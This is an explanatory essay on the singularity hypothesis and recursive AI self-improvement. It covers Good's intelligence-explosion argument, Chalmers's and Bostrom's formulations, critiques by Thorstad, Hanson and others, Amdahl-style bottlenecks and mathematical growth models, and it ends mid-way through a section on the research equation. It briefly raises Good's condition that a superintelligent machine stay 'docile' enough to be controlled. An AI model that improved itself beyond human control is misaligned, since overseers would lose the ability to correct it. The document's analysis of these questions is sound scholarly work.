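# The singularity hypothesis and the bottlenecks that may limit AI progress

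## What the singularity hypothesis claims

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) able to improve AI could start a feedback loop that would quickly raise machine intelligence far above the human level. Mathematicians were discussing the idea by the 1950s, and science-fiction writers, philosophers and economists took it up later. Since about 2024, as AI systems have begun to do a real share of the work at the companies that build them, much of the debate has shifted to what might slow or stop the loop. The proposed bottlenecks include shortages of chips, data or good ideas, and research steps that nobody can speed up.

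### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing during the Second World War, made the argument several times. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) argued that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) described how this might happen. Good reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years involved human forms, so the hard part should be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more than the lizard machine, but one with that of a baby Newton would cost only slightly more again. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was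 built, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper successor. Good used "explosive" to mean far faster than any science had ever progressed.

The version that people still quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
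2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Many later quotations of Good leave out his condition that the machine be docile. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge kept it, and complained that Good had not pursued the disturbing part of his idea.

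Given the definition, the argument is hard to dispute up to step 3. The conclusion depends mainly on step 4, where "could design even better machines" leaves open how much better the machines would be and how long designing them would take. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor manages a further 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues similarly, in economic terms, that an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if the loop depends on some input that runs short.

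In the 1962 essay, Good considered whether machine intelligence has a ceiling and called it "odds on" that none exists. In a note at the end, an editor was more doubtful, suggesting that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. Good guessed that the machines would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that one would exist by the end of the century. Both predictions were wrong, which suggests he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but this isn't evidence about what such a machine would do once built.

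### Four claims that come apart

The hypothesis bundles together four claims:

- AI systems will do the work of AI research.
- This will make AI progress faster.
- The speed-up will sustain itself, with each gain in ability bringing the next one sooner.
- The process will end far above the human level.

People can accept the first two and reject the rest. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert does so in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Interconnects. Lambert grants that AI tools are transforming research and engineering jobs and expects very rapid progress in the near term. But runaway self-improvement requires a loop that closes, amplifies itself, and keeps running without losing efficiency to friction. Lambert expects friction to prevent this, and predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

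The claim that the speed-up sustains itself needs a careful definition because AI companies have also been rapidly adding staff and chips, which speeds up progress with or without a feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues therefore call an acceleration self-sustaining only if AI systems are enough to accelerate progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. They roughly calculated in September 2026 that the feedback is real and strengthening but not yet strong enough to meet this definition. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop as epidemiologists model a disease, with a reproduction number that measures whether small improvements grow or die away from one development cycle to the next. In that model, the pace of progress is not a reliable sign of self-amplification, because progress can be rapid without it and it can begin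 before any acceleration is visible.

Philosophers including David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom have defended the singularity hypothesis. David Thorstad, a philosopher who criticizes it, describes its advocates as expecting machines "orders of magnitude more intelligent than their human creators". The self-improvement loop requires only skill at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration in which systems rapidly get better at improving algorithms, and probably also at mathematics, coding and other work that is easy to check, while the broader abilities that drive the economy improve more slowly.

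### Two senses of "singularity"

In the loose sense, a singularity is an upheaval so large that earlier ways of understanding the world stop working. The word goes back at least to the mathematician John von Neumann. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes a colleague's recollection of von Neumann talking about an approaching singularity beyond which human affairs "could not continue" as people had known them. Vinge linked the word to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

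In the strict sense, which comes from mathematics, a singularity is a finite date at which a growing quantity becomes infinite. Under linear growth, a quantity gains the same amount every year, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. For example, a quantity that starts at 10 and gains 10 a year doubles after one year, again after two more, and again after four more. Under exponential growth, the doubling time stays constant. Under hyperbolic growth, it shrinks by a constant factor each time. If the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on, then infinitely many doublings fit into two years, and the quantity becomes infinite at the end of the second year.

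Faster-than-exponential growth does not have to end in a singularity, where a quantity becomes infinite by a particular date. Suppose successive doublings take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on. The sum of these times grows without limit, so growth speeds up forever but the quantity is still finite on every date. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who call this a "Type I" growth explosion and use "Type II" for growth that reaches infinity.

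*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) notes that progress goes to infinity only in simplified models, and that real software and chips would hit limits and level off. An economist's statement that a model "generates a singularity" is therefore best read as a claim that growth accelerates steeply until something outside the model stops it.

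"Intelligence explosion" also has two meanings. It usually means a large acceleration of AI progress, caused by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it more strictly, to mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. An argument against the strict version may not apply to the usual one.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement

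The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s while extending Good's argument. Everyone uses it to mean AI systems that help to build better AI systems, which then help more. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared definitions and found that they otherwise differ. Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI development. Lambert applies it only to feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), reserve it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help.

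Recursive self-improvement is already under way by the weakest definition, since AI systems now write most of the code at Anthropic, a leading AI company. By Favaro and Clark's definition, it had not begun when they wrote. Autonomy is also neither necessary nor sufficient for acceleration. A fully automated laboratory could still slow down as the easy discoveries ran out, and a laboratory with people in charge of every project could speed up year after year. A headline saying that recursive self-improvement has begun therefore means little until the reader knows which definition the writer is using.

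### What there is to improve

Most of today's leading AI systems are large language models. These are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable numerical settings. Developers build them in two stages. In pretraining, the network is trained to predict the next word throughout an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts the settings after every batch to reduce the errors. In post-training, developers make the model useful by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding answers that people rate highly, and having it practise tasks, such as programming problems, where a computer can check the result. Running the finished model is called inference. Training and inference both take computing power, or compute, and so do the many experiments researchers run to find out which methods work.

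Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), identify two sources of AI progress. The first is more compute, along with more data to use it on. They describe OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) as basically a scaled-up GPT-2, yet GPT-3 could write working code and translate between languages, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. The second source is better software, which includes nearly everything else: the design of the network, the training method, the choice of data, and the tools around the finished model. When better methods get the same performance from less compute, researchers call it algorithmic progress.

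A scaling law is a curve, fitted to past training runs, that describes how a model's prediction error falls as compute increases. In a common form, the error, or loss, is L = E + k/C^a, where C is compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and k and a are constants that researchers estimate from the runs. The exponent a is small. If it is 0.05, ten times the compute shrinks the removable part of the error by about 11%, and shrinking the remainder by another 11% takes ten times as much again. Such curves have made progress unusually predictable and show why it is expensive, but they do not measure how useful a lower error is. Lambert stresses that a model can score better at predicting text without users finding it any more productive.

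### Three feedback loops

There are three places where AI could feed back into this process, and Davidson and colleagues separate them:

- **Software.** AI finds better algorithms, training methods and data.
- **Chip technology.** AI designs better chips and the equipment that makes them.
- **Chip production.** AI and robots build more chips.

The loops differ most in how long each cycle takes. A company can use a better training method on the machines it already owns. A better chip has to be manufactured before anyone can use it, and more chips may require new factories and power stations. This is why much of the debate concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone drives the acceleration while the stock of chips stays fixed. In a slower, economic loop, better models bring in more revenue, which buys more chips and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce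 Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the technological and economic loops and finds that growth becomes explosive if together they overcome diminishing returns.

In February 2025, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill roughly estimated how far each loop could go. They measured progress in "effective compute", the amount of computing that would have given the same result with the old methods. They put the room for improvement at about 13 factors of ten for software, 6 for chip technology, and 5 for chip production with energy captured on Earth. For software, they estimated that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations and guessed that GPT-6, then unreleased, would take 10^29, which leaves 5 factors of ten before machines learn as efficiently as people. Better study material and better algorithms than the brain's would add between 4 and 12 more.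 The total ranges from 9 to 17, so the midpoint of 13 deserves little trust. Even the low end leaves a lot of room, though, so the physical ceiling is a weak argument against an explosion. If anything stops the loop, it will probably do so long before progress reaches that ceiling.

### Bottlenecks and Amdahl's law

A bottleneck is an input or step that people cannot expand or speed up as fast as the rest, so that it sets the pace of the whole. The standard way to put a number on this comes from computer engineering. Take a job that lasts one unit of time, and speed up a fraction f of it by a factor of s. That fraction now takes f/s, the remainder still takes 1 − f, and the job as a whole gets faster by

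speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. If 90% of the work runs 100 times faster, the job takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of its original time, so it runs about 9 times faster. Even if that 90% took no time at all, the job would run only 10 times faster. If 99% of the work ran 100 times faster, the job would run about 50 times faster. Past a certain point, then, automating the remaining tasks matters much more than making the machines faster.

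Favaro and Clark report that AI at Anthropic now produces code so quickly that human review has become a bottleneck. Lambert expects managing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, to become a bottleneck too. A researcher can make good use of three or four agents, but few people could think up 300 or 400 tasks for them every day.

The law still allows an intelligence explosion by the usual definition, since a ninefold speed-up would fit nine years of research at the old pace into one. It rules out endless acceleration if the work that AI does not speed up stays fixed, but that work may change. The formula assumes an unchanging list of tasks, whereas people can do more of the tasks that have become easier, and AI systems may learn to do the part that once needed a human.

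Compute and data are among the bottlenecks that come up most often. Compute is the most tangible. Training, running automated researchers and testing their proposals all need chips, and even excellent proposals are of little use until there are chips to test them on. Data is a bottleneck because models learn from examples, and good examples may run short.

A shortage of ideas might limit progress in two ways. Discoveries may get harder to make as a field matures, so that the same effort yields less. Current methods may also lack something essential that refining them can't supply. Favaro and Clark allow that more compute and data might not give AI the judgement of a great researcher. Progress would then have to wait for a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the transformer, the network design behind all current frontier models. They think this is unlikely. They argue that such breakthroughs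 arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI already does well. Lambert agrees that AI will be excellent at that kind of work but doubts that it will produce the next breakthrough.

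## The philosophical arguments for and against

### Prediction, acceleration and feedback

Three different ideas go by the name "singularity". Good describes a feedback loop in which machines design better machines. Vinge's 1993 essay claims that once greater-than-human minds exist, people can no longer foresee what will happen. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that technology has been speeding up all along, because people use each generation of tools to build the next. Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns and expects computing power to keep growing exponentially until it far exceeds that of human brains.

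Each of these ideas could be wrong without the others being wrong. Vinge's doesn't depend on feedback or on how fast AI improves, since a single step beyond the human level would be enough. Its weakness is that people can often predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could predict that it would win even though they could not predict its moves.

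Kurzweil's claim depends on extending past curves, above all Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It fails if the curves bend, as the related curve for single-processor speed did in 2004. It also fits badly with Good's argument. Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why his chart showed computing power growing at the same pace even once computers were a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep Moore's law going. But human engineers set that pace, and engineers who think far faster ought to beat it. If Good is right, Kurzweil's smooth curve is too slow, and steady exponential growth in computing is not evidence for an intelligence explosion.

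### The premises of the feedback argument

The most careful statement of Good's argument comes from Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is then:

1. There will be AI before long.
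2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every line of the argument also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

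Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the second argument is flawed because anyone who asks how likely evolution was to produce intelligence must live where it did, however unlikely that was. For this reason, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role in *The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012).

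Premise 2 depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is extendible because developers can refine the learning algorithm and train for longer, while having children is not. Developers have improved language models in roughly this way since 2010, so premise 2 looks stronger now than it did then.

Most of the dispute is about premise 3. If the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some ratio, and every system can build a successor that exceeds it by at least the same ratio, the sequence will eventually pass any given level of intelligence. For this step, Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold until systems reach AI++. If AI++ means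 a hundred times human intelligence, that takes 49 generations with gains of 10% each, or 12 with gains of 50%.

The number of generations doesn't determine how long each one takes. To argue that AI++ will come "soon after" AI+, Chalmers also assumes that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than brains. But a designer that thinks quickly may still have to wait for a training run to finish, and if each generation took a year, 49 generations would take nearly half a century.

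The proportionality thesis itself has little support. Chalmers's main evidence is that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average human could design nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objects that this is a single example from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. He also argues that it confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still could not have designed a computer.

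Chalmers answers the second complaint by restating the argument without mentioning intelligence. His restatement applies to any capacity G, perhaps programming ability, for which systems with more G can create systems with proportionately more G again. If G explodes, so does any other capacity that rises with it. This version avoids disputes about what intelligence is, but it raises the question of which capacities rise with G. Chalmers finds such a link easier to believe for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

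The first complaint still stands. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had objected earlier that a series of ever-smaller gains converges to a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule out ever-smaller gains. That is true, but it makes the entire argument depend on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on that thesis. He also repeated a parody by a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a "superteacher" could teach even better teachers and a "teaching explosion" would unquestionably follow. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, and hardly anyone would accept its conclusion, so if machine design is different, the reason must lie in facts about machine design.

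Chalmers sorts possible obstacles to a singularity into three groups. Structural obstacles would prevent any capacity from amplifying itself. Human intelligence might be near the maximum or too low to start the process, or returns might diminish. Correlation obstacles would confine an explosion to some capacity that people care little about. Manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, are either situational, such as disasters and resource shortages, or motivational, where people or machines choose not to build the next system or stop others from building it. He considers motivational defeaters the most likely. Since he counts resource shortages as defeaters, someone could accept his whole argument and still expect a lack of chips or electricity to stop the process.

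### Effort divided by difficulty

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the question into a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. An intelligence explosion requires high optimization power and low recalcitrance for a sustained period. Bostrom thought the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take years at most, and possibly only hours or days.

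He offers five reasons why recalcitrance might be low:

- Once engineers can emulate one human brain, they may find quick ways to simplify and speed up the emulation.
- A system can absorb far more knowledge, for example by training on a whole library.
- It can run on more or faster hardware.
- A single clever software insight might be all that is missing.
- A system whose general reasoning passes some threshold might turn that reasoning on its own improvement.

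Thorstad finds the first three reasons plausible but too weak, since each describes a burst of easy gains without giving a reason for it to last. He thinks the last two just restate the hope that an explosion will happen. This seems fair, although Bostrom's second reason has held up better than Thorstad's treatment suggests. Thorstad doubted that absorbing the Library of Congress would take a machine very far, because humanity already has it. But no single person has read it all. Training on most of the world's public text was a large part of how language models became useful, though it did not produce superintelligence.

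The formula alone doesn't imply an intelligence explosion. If a system's contribution to its own design is proportional to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential and might be slow. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that doubling a system's intelligence halves the difficulty of gaining each further unit. In his example, intelligence then goes to infinity after 18 months.

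His evidence for this assumption is Moore's law combined with progress in software. If a roughly constant design effort has doubled capacity every 18 months, then the effort needed to add each unit of capacity has halved over the same period. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, because doubling chip density took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He also objects that having millions of times more transistors did not make computers millions of times more intelligent.

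Thorstad's correction about effort weakens Bostrom's model less than it appears to. Recalcitrance is the effort per unit gained, whereas the eighteenfold rise is in the effort per doubling. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the effort per added transistor still fell more than 100,000-fold. If intelligence tracked transistor counts, Bostrom's model would still predict an intelligence explosion. Thorstad's case against the model therefore depends on his other correction, about how intelligence relates to hardware.

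### One project or a whole economy

Yudkowsky asks what returns a mind gets from reinvesting its gains in its own improvement. He illustrates the question with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the neutron count took two minutes to double because about 0.6% of the neutrons came from slower decays. If all the neutrons had been prompt, meaning released immediately by fission, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. The speed of growth therefore depends heavily on the delay between rounds as well as the return on each round.

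Yudkowsky argues that a self-improving AI could have both a high return and a short delay, because it could rewrite its software or rent more computers without waiting for new factories. He relies mainly on three considerations:

- Evolution does not seem to have needed ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains did not become drastically harder to improve as they approached ours.
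- People have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in bigger or faster brains, so the history of human technology understates what a mind could do if it were able to.
- The quality of a mind matters more than the number of minds, since no number of chimpanzees can replace a human researcher.

Evidence from evolution counts against the view that each small gain in intelligence near the human level is exponentially harder than the last, though Yudkowsky calls his own summary of that evidence "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence is hard to apply to AI because natural selection and engineering are different processes, and what was easy for one may be hard for the other. Yudkowsky also lists historical cases with quite different curves of returns. In one, the number of scientific papers grew exponentially while the rate of progress may have stayed flat. He concludes that no single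 law of returns covers all the cases.

The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's main opponent, argued with him about the question in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008 and in a live debate in 2011. Hanson accepts that growth may accelerate. He sees history as a sequence of growth modes, each much faster than the one before, that began with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. In 2008 he suggested that the world economy might double every week to month in the next mode, compared with about every fifteen years now.

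Hanson doubts that a "local" explosion will happen. In the scenario he describes, quoted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a single AI system and a small team, with resources "tiny on a global scale", find one big innovation in software architecture and quickly pull ahead. Hanson thinks that intelligence is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, and that getting better at so many tasks takes many separate improvements. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as saying that innovations are typically tiny compared to the world economy. One project would have to out-innovate everyone else combined, and he sees no reason why it could.

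Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about method. Hanson prefers the "outside view", which means forecasting an event from the record of similar past events, and he distrusts new theoretical concepts that are untested on familiar cases. Yudkowsky answers with the Lucas critique, a warning from economics that an observed regularity can break down when the behaviour that produced it changes. Growth trends from an economy run by human brains might not hold if those brains changed. He adds that people who take the outside view choose different sets of past events. Hanson uses economic transitions, Kurzweil uses Moore's law, and one online commenter used beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have "a 0% success rate".

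Later developments partly support each side. One architecture, the transformer, brought large gains across many kinds of task, which one would not expect from Hanson's picture of countless separate improvements. But the design was public, many companies adopted it, and much of the progress since then has come from accumulated refinements and much more compute. The leading AI companies are also far larger than the small team in the local scenario, though they are still only a small part of the world economy. Hanson's objection is mostly about who would end up ahead. Even if he is right, the feedback loop could run through the whole AI industry, with many companies building on each other's work.

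### Objections to fast growth

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes only the claims about growth, and gives five reasons to doubt them.

The first argument is that the singularity hypothesis is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. Sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth is rare, and people have wrongly predicted it before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and calculated that it would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

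How extraordinary the claim is depends on how strong it is and what we compare it with. In the comments under *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader replied that economic growth has sped up for most of history, so further acceleration would continue an old pattern. The population example shows how such a pattern can end, so this reply raises the starting probability without making it high. Another reader asked why growth must be "sustained". Thorstad answered that a short burst would be like population growth between 1800 and 2000, impressive but hardly a break in history. This is a good answer to the claim that machines will exceed us as we exceed mice. It is a much weaker answer to the claim that there will be an intelligence explosion in the usual sense, because that could be a few months of very fast progress that then stops.

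Thorstad's second objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, and argues that the difficulty comes from the problem itself, so replacing human researchers with machines doesn't remove it. He seems to be right. The best reply, from a commenter on the *Summary* post, is that progress can still accelerate if AI adds research effort faster than the difficulty rises. Suppose each doubling of AI performance takes 20% more effort than the last but also doubles the effort available. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 7.2 and the one after that 4.3. If each doubling instead takes two and a half times as much effort as the last, and still doubles the effort available, the next two take 15 months and almost 19. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so settling whether progress accelerates requires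 measuring how much harder they get and how much useful effort the better AI adds.

Thorstad's third objection, which uses the same reasoning as Amdahl's law, is that a single bottleneck would be enough to "halt" an intelligence explosion. But that reasoning shows only that a bottleneck limits the speed-up. The limit may be high, so the objection applies mainly to growth that keeps accelerating for many rounds. Yudkowsky would add that an intelligent system, unlike a pile of uranium, looks for ways round an obstacle. However, sometimes there are none, or the way round is slow, like building a chip factory.

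The fourth objection is that growth runs into physical constraints. Thorstad's evidence is the slowing of Moore's law, as transistors approach the size of atoms and factories cost billions. This slowdown matters much less for a software intelligence explosion. Human brains also seem unlikely to be close to any physical limit on thought. Yudkowsky notes that nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and that each operation in the brain gives off about a million times the theoretical minimum heat. Thorstad could instead appeal to lower limits. Ord (2026) lists several in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, including the best that neural networks can do with a given amount of compute and the best that any system can learn from the available data.

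### The problem of choosing a scale

The fifth objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. Thorstad cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If that holds generally, even exponential growth in intelligence would require faster-than-exponential growth in computing power.

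The computer scientist Ed Felten had used chess to make a similar argument on the Princeton CITP blog in 2018. Computer chess ratings rose almost linearly for more than 30 years, although both hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. Felten argued that if designing machines is like playing chess, there will be no intelligence explosion. If the rate of improvement depends on the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence at time T grows only like T log T, barely faster than a straight line.

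Ord replies that the straight line comes from the choice of units. A chess player's Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a more basic quantity called strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and 800 points means 100 to 1. So when a program's rating grows linearly, its strength grows exponentially, and its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by the same factor every year.

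If the quantity that grows like T log T in Felten's formula is a rating, then the strength behind it grows roughly like T to the power T, which eventually overtakes every exponential. This faster growth comes only from measuring the same machines on a different scale.

Ord's point answers the chess and Go versions of the objection. It doesn't necessarily answer the others, because a weather forecast has no Elo rating, and the natural unit of progress may be an extra day of reliable forecasting. It also doesn't show that an intelligence explosion will happen, because the odds of beating a fixed opponent at chess are no better than the Elo rating as a measure of usefulness in AI research.

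The arguments in favour also depend on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers conceded in 2010 that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. If successive machines score 100, 110 and 121, each gains 10% over the last. On a logarithmic scale the gains are equal in size, so they shrink as percentages, and the proportionality thesis holds on the first scale but not the second. Chalmers restricts the argument to measures that match our intuitions about intelligence, but intuition probably can't distinguish a scale from its logarithm for machines far beyond anything we know. Bostrom's recalcitrance also depends on the scale, because a steady doubling of intelligence at constant effort looks like falling recalcitrance if one counts units and constant recalcitrance if one counts doublings.

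Whether progress counts as a singularity can depend on how it is measured. Ord shows that if a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm, so these two measures give the same answer about whether there is a singularity in the strict sense. Other pairs of measures can give different answers. For example, if the average time a system works before making a mistake goes to infinity, the percentage of answers it gets right only rises to 100%. Ord warns that the time horizon METR uses, the length of task a model can complete, is somewhat like the average time before a mistake. It could become infinite while the system still lacked important abilities, such as continual learning or creativity.

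Measurements of time don't depend on the scale used for intelligence either. One can compare how long human researchers alone would have needed to get from one model to the next with how long it takes with AI's help. Ord gives the example of a constant tenfold speed-up, which would deliver a decade of human-only progress every year. He thinks this could be dangerous even though the progress curve would keep its shape. The usual definition of an intelligence explosion also compares times this way, so it avoids most of the trouble about units.

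### Which premises are empirical

Argument alone can show that Good's "unquestionably" was too strong and that several popular refutations of the singularity hypothesis fail. It can't establish how quickly AI research gets harder, how much research effort better AI adds, how long each round of improvement takes, or how far skill at AI research carries over to other work.

Without the numbers, much of the dispute has been about who bears the burden of proof. Felten and Thorstad put it on those who predict an explosion, while Chalmers also asks opponents to say which premise fails. Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is a reasonable standard for believing in an explosion, but a fairly small probability may be enough to justify preparing for one. Chalmers thought that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it.

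We can learn more from measurements about the usual kind of explosion than about a singularity in the strict sense. Thorstad objects that one episode from Turing's day cannot show that returns stay high. Ord generalises this objection, arguing that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no finite stretch of data can confirm or rule out growth to infinity, because returns may rise or fall later. This also applies to sceptics who extrapolate from falling returns. But a compression of several years' progress into a few months covers only a limited stretch of the curve, and data from just before or during that stretch are evidence about whether it is happening.

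## When self-improvement speeds up in mathematical models

### Solomonoff, Moravec and the exponent

A mathematical model can show which quantities determine whether a feedback loop speeds up, even when nobody knows their values. An early example comes from the American AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, and Ord retells it in simplified form. Suppose human researchers make computers twice as fast every two years, until programs running on those computers take over the work. The programs' first doubling also takes two years, but they then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on, with infinitely many doublings fitting into the four years after the programs take over.

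Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a slower version in which somebody has to buy the artificial researchers. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Then

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = k c

Here R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the entire human community. Solomonoff set k so that x doubles every four years while c stays at 1. When c reaches 2, the doubling time falls to two years.

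In this model, any steady spending takes c to infinity. c gets there in about 4.5 years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1, and about 21.5 years if R is 0.01, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually show where the equations stop being valid, and he predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

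The model makes research easier than it really is by assuming that twice as many researchers always make progress twice as fast, and that the tenth doubling is as easy as the first. Neither assumption held for Moore's law, which needed ever more researchers and ever more expensive factories. Solomonoff recognised that the model's result depended on computing continuing to get cheaper, which had so far required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. His only basis for expecting more such technologies was "a faith based on performance of the past".

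The roboticist Hans Moravec tested how far such assumptions could be weakened before the infinity disappeared. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models computers that produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their total power. If each new piece of knowledge multiplies that power, the model has a singularity. Moravec thought this too optimistic, because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. If computing power is instead proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. But if knowledge increases both the power of each computer and the number of computers, total power grows as the square of knowledge, and the model again has a singularity.

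Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the boundary between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in finite time. If dx/dt = x^k and x starts at 1, growth is exponential when k = 1, and for any larger k, x reaches infinity at time 1/(k − 1). That is 1 unit of time if k is 2, 10 units if k is 1.1, and 100 units if k is 1.01. Moravec also found an intermediate case, dx/dt = x(1 + log x), in which x grows as an exponential of an exponential, faster than any ordinary exponential but without a singularity.

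Models with explosive growth are easy to write down. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found that even slightly increasing returns generally produce radical growth, and that economists often chose their equations to prevent it. A singularity in a model is therefore weak evidence unless there are good reasons for the model's exponent.

### The research equation

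Most recent models take their exponent from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The other two constants describe the obstacles that Solomonoff left out.

λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way and make some of the same discoveries. If λ is 1, doubling their number doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.6, it raises the pace by only about 52%.

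β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, δ L^λ / A^β. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls by 29% every time the technology doubles. Solomonoff's rule for computing power is the special case where λ is 1 and β is 0.

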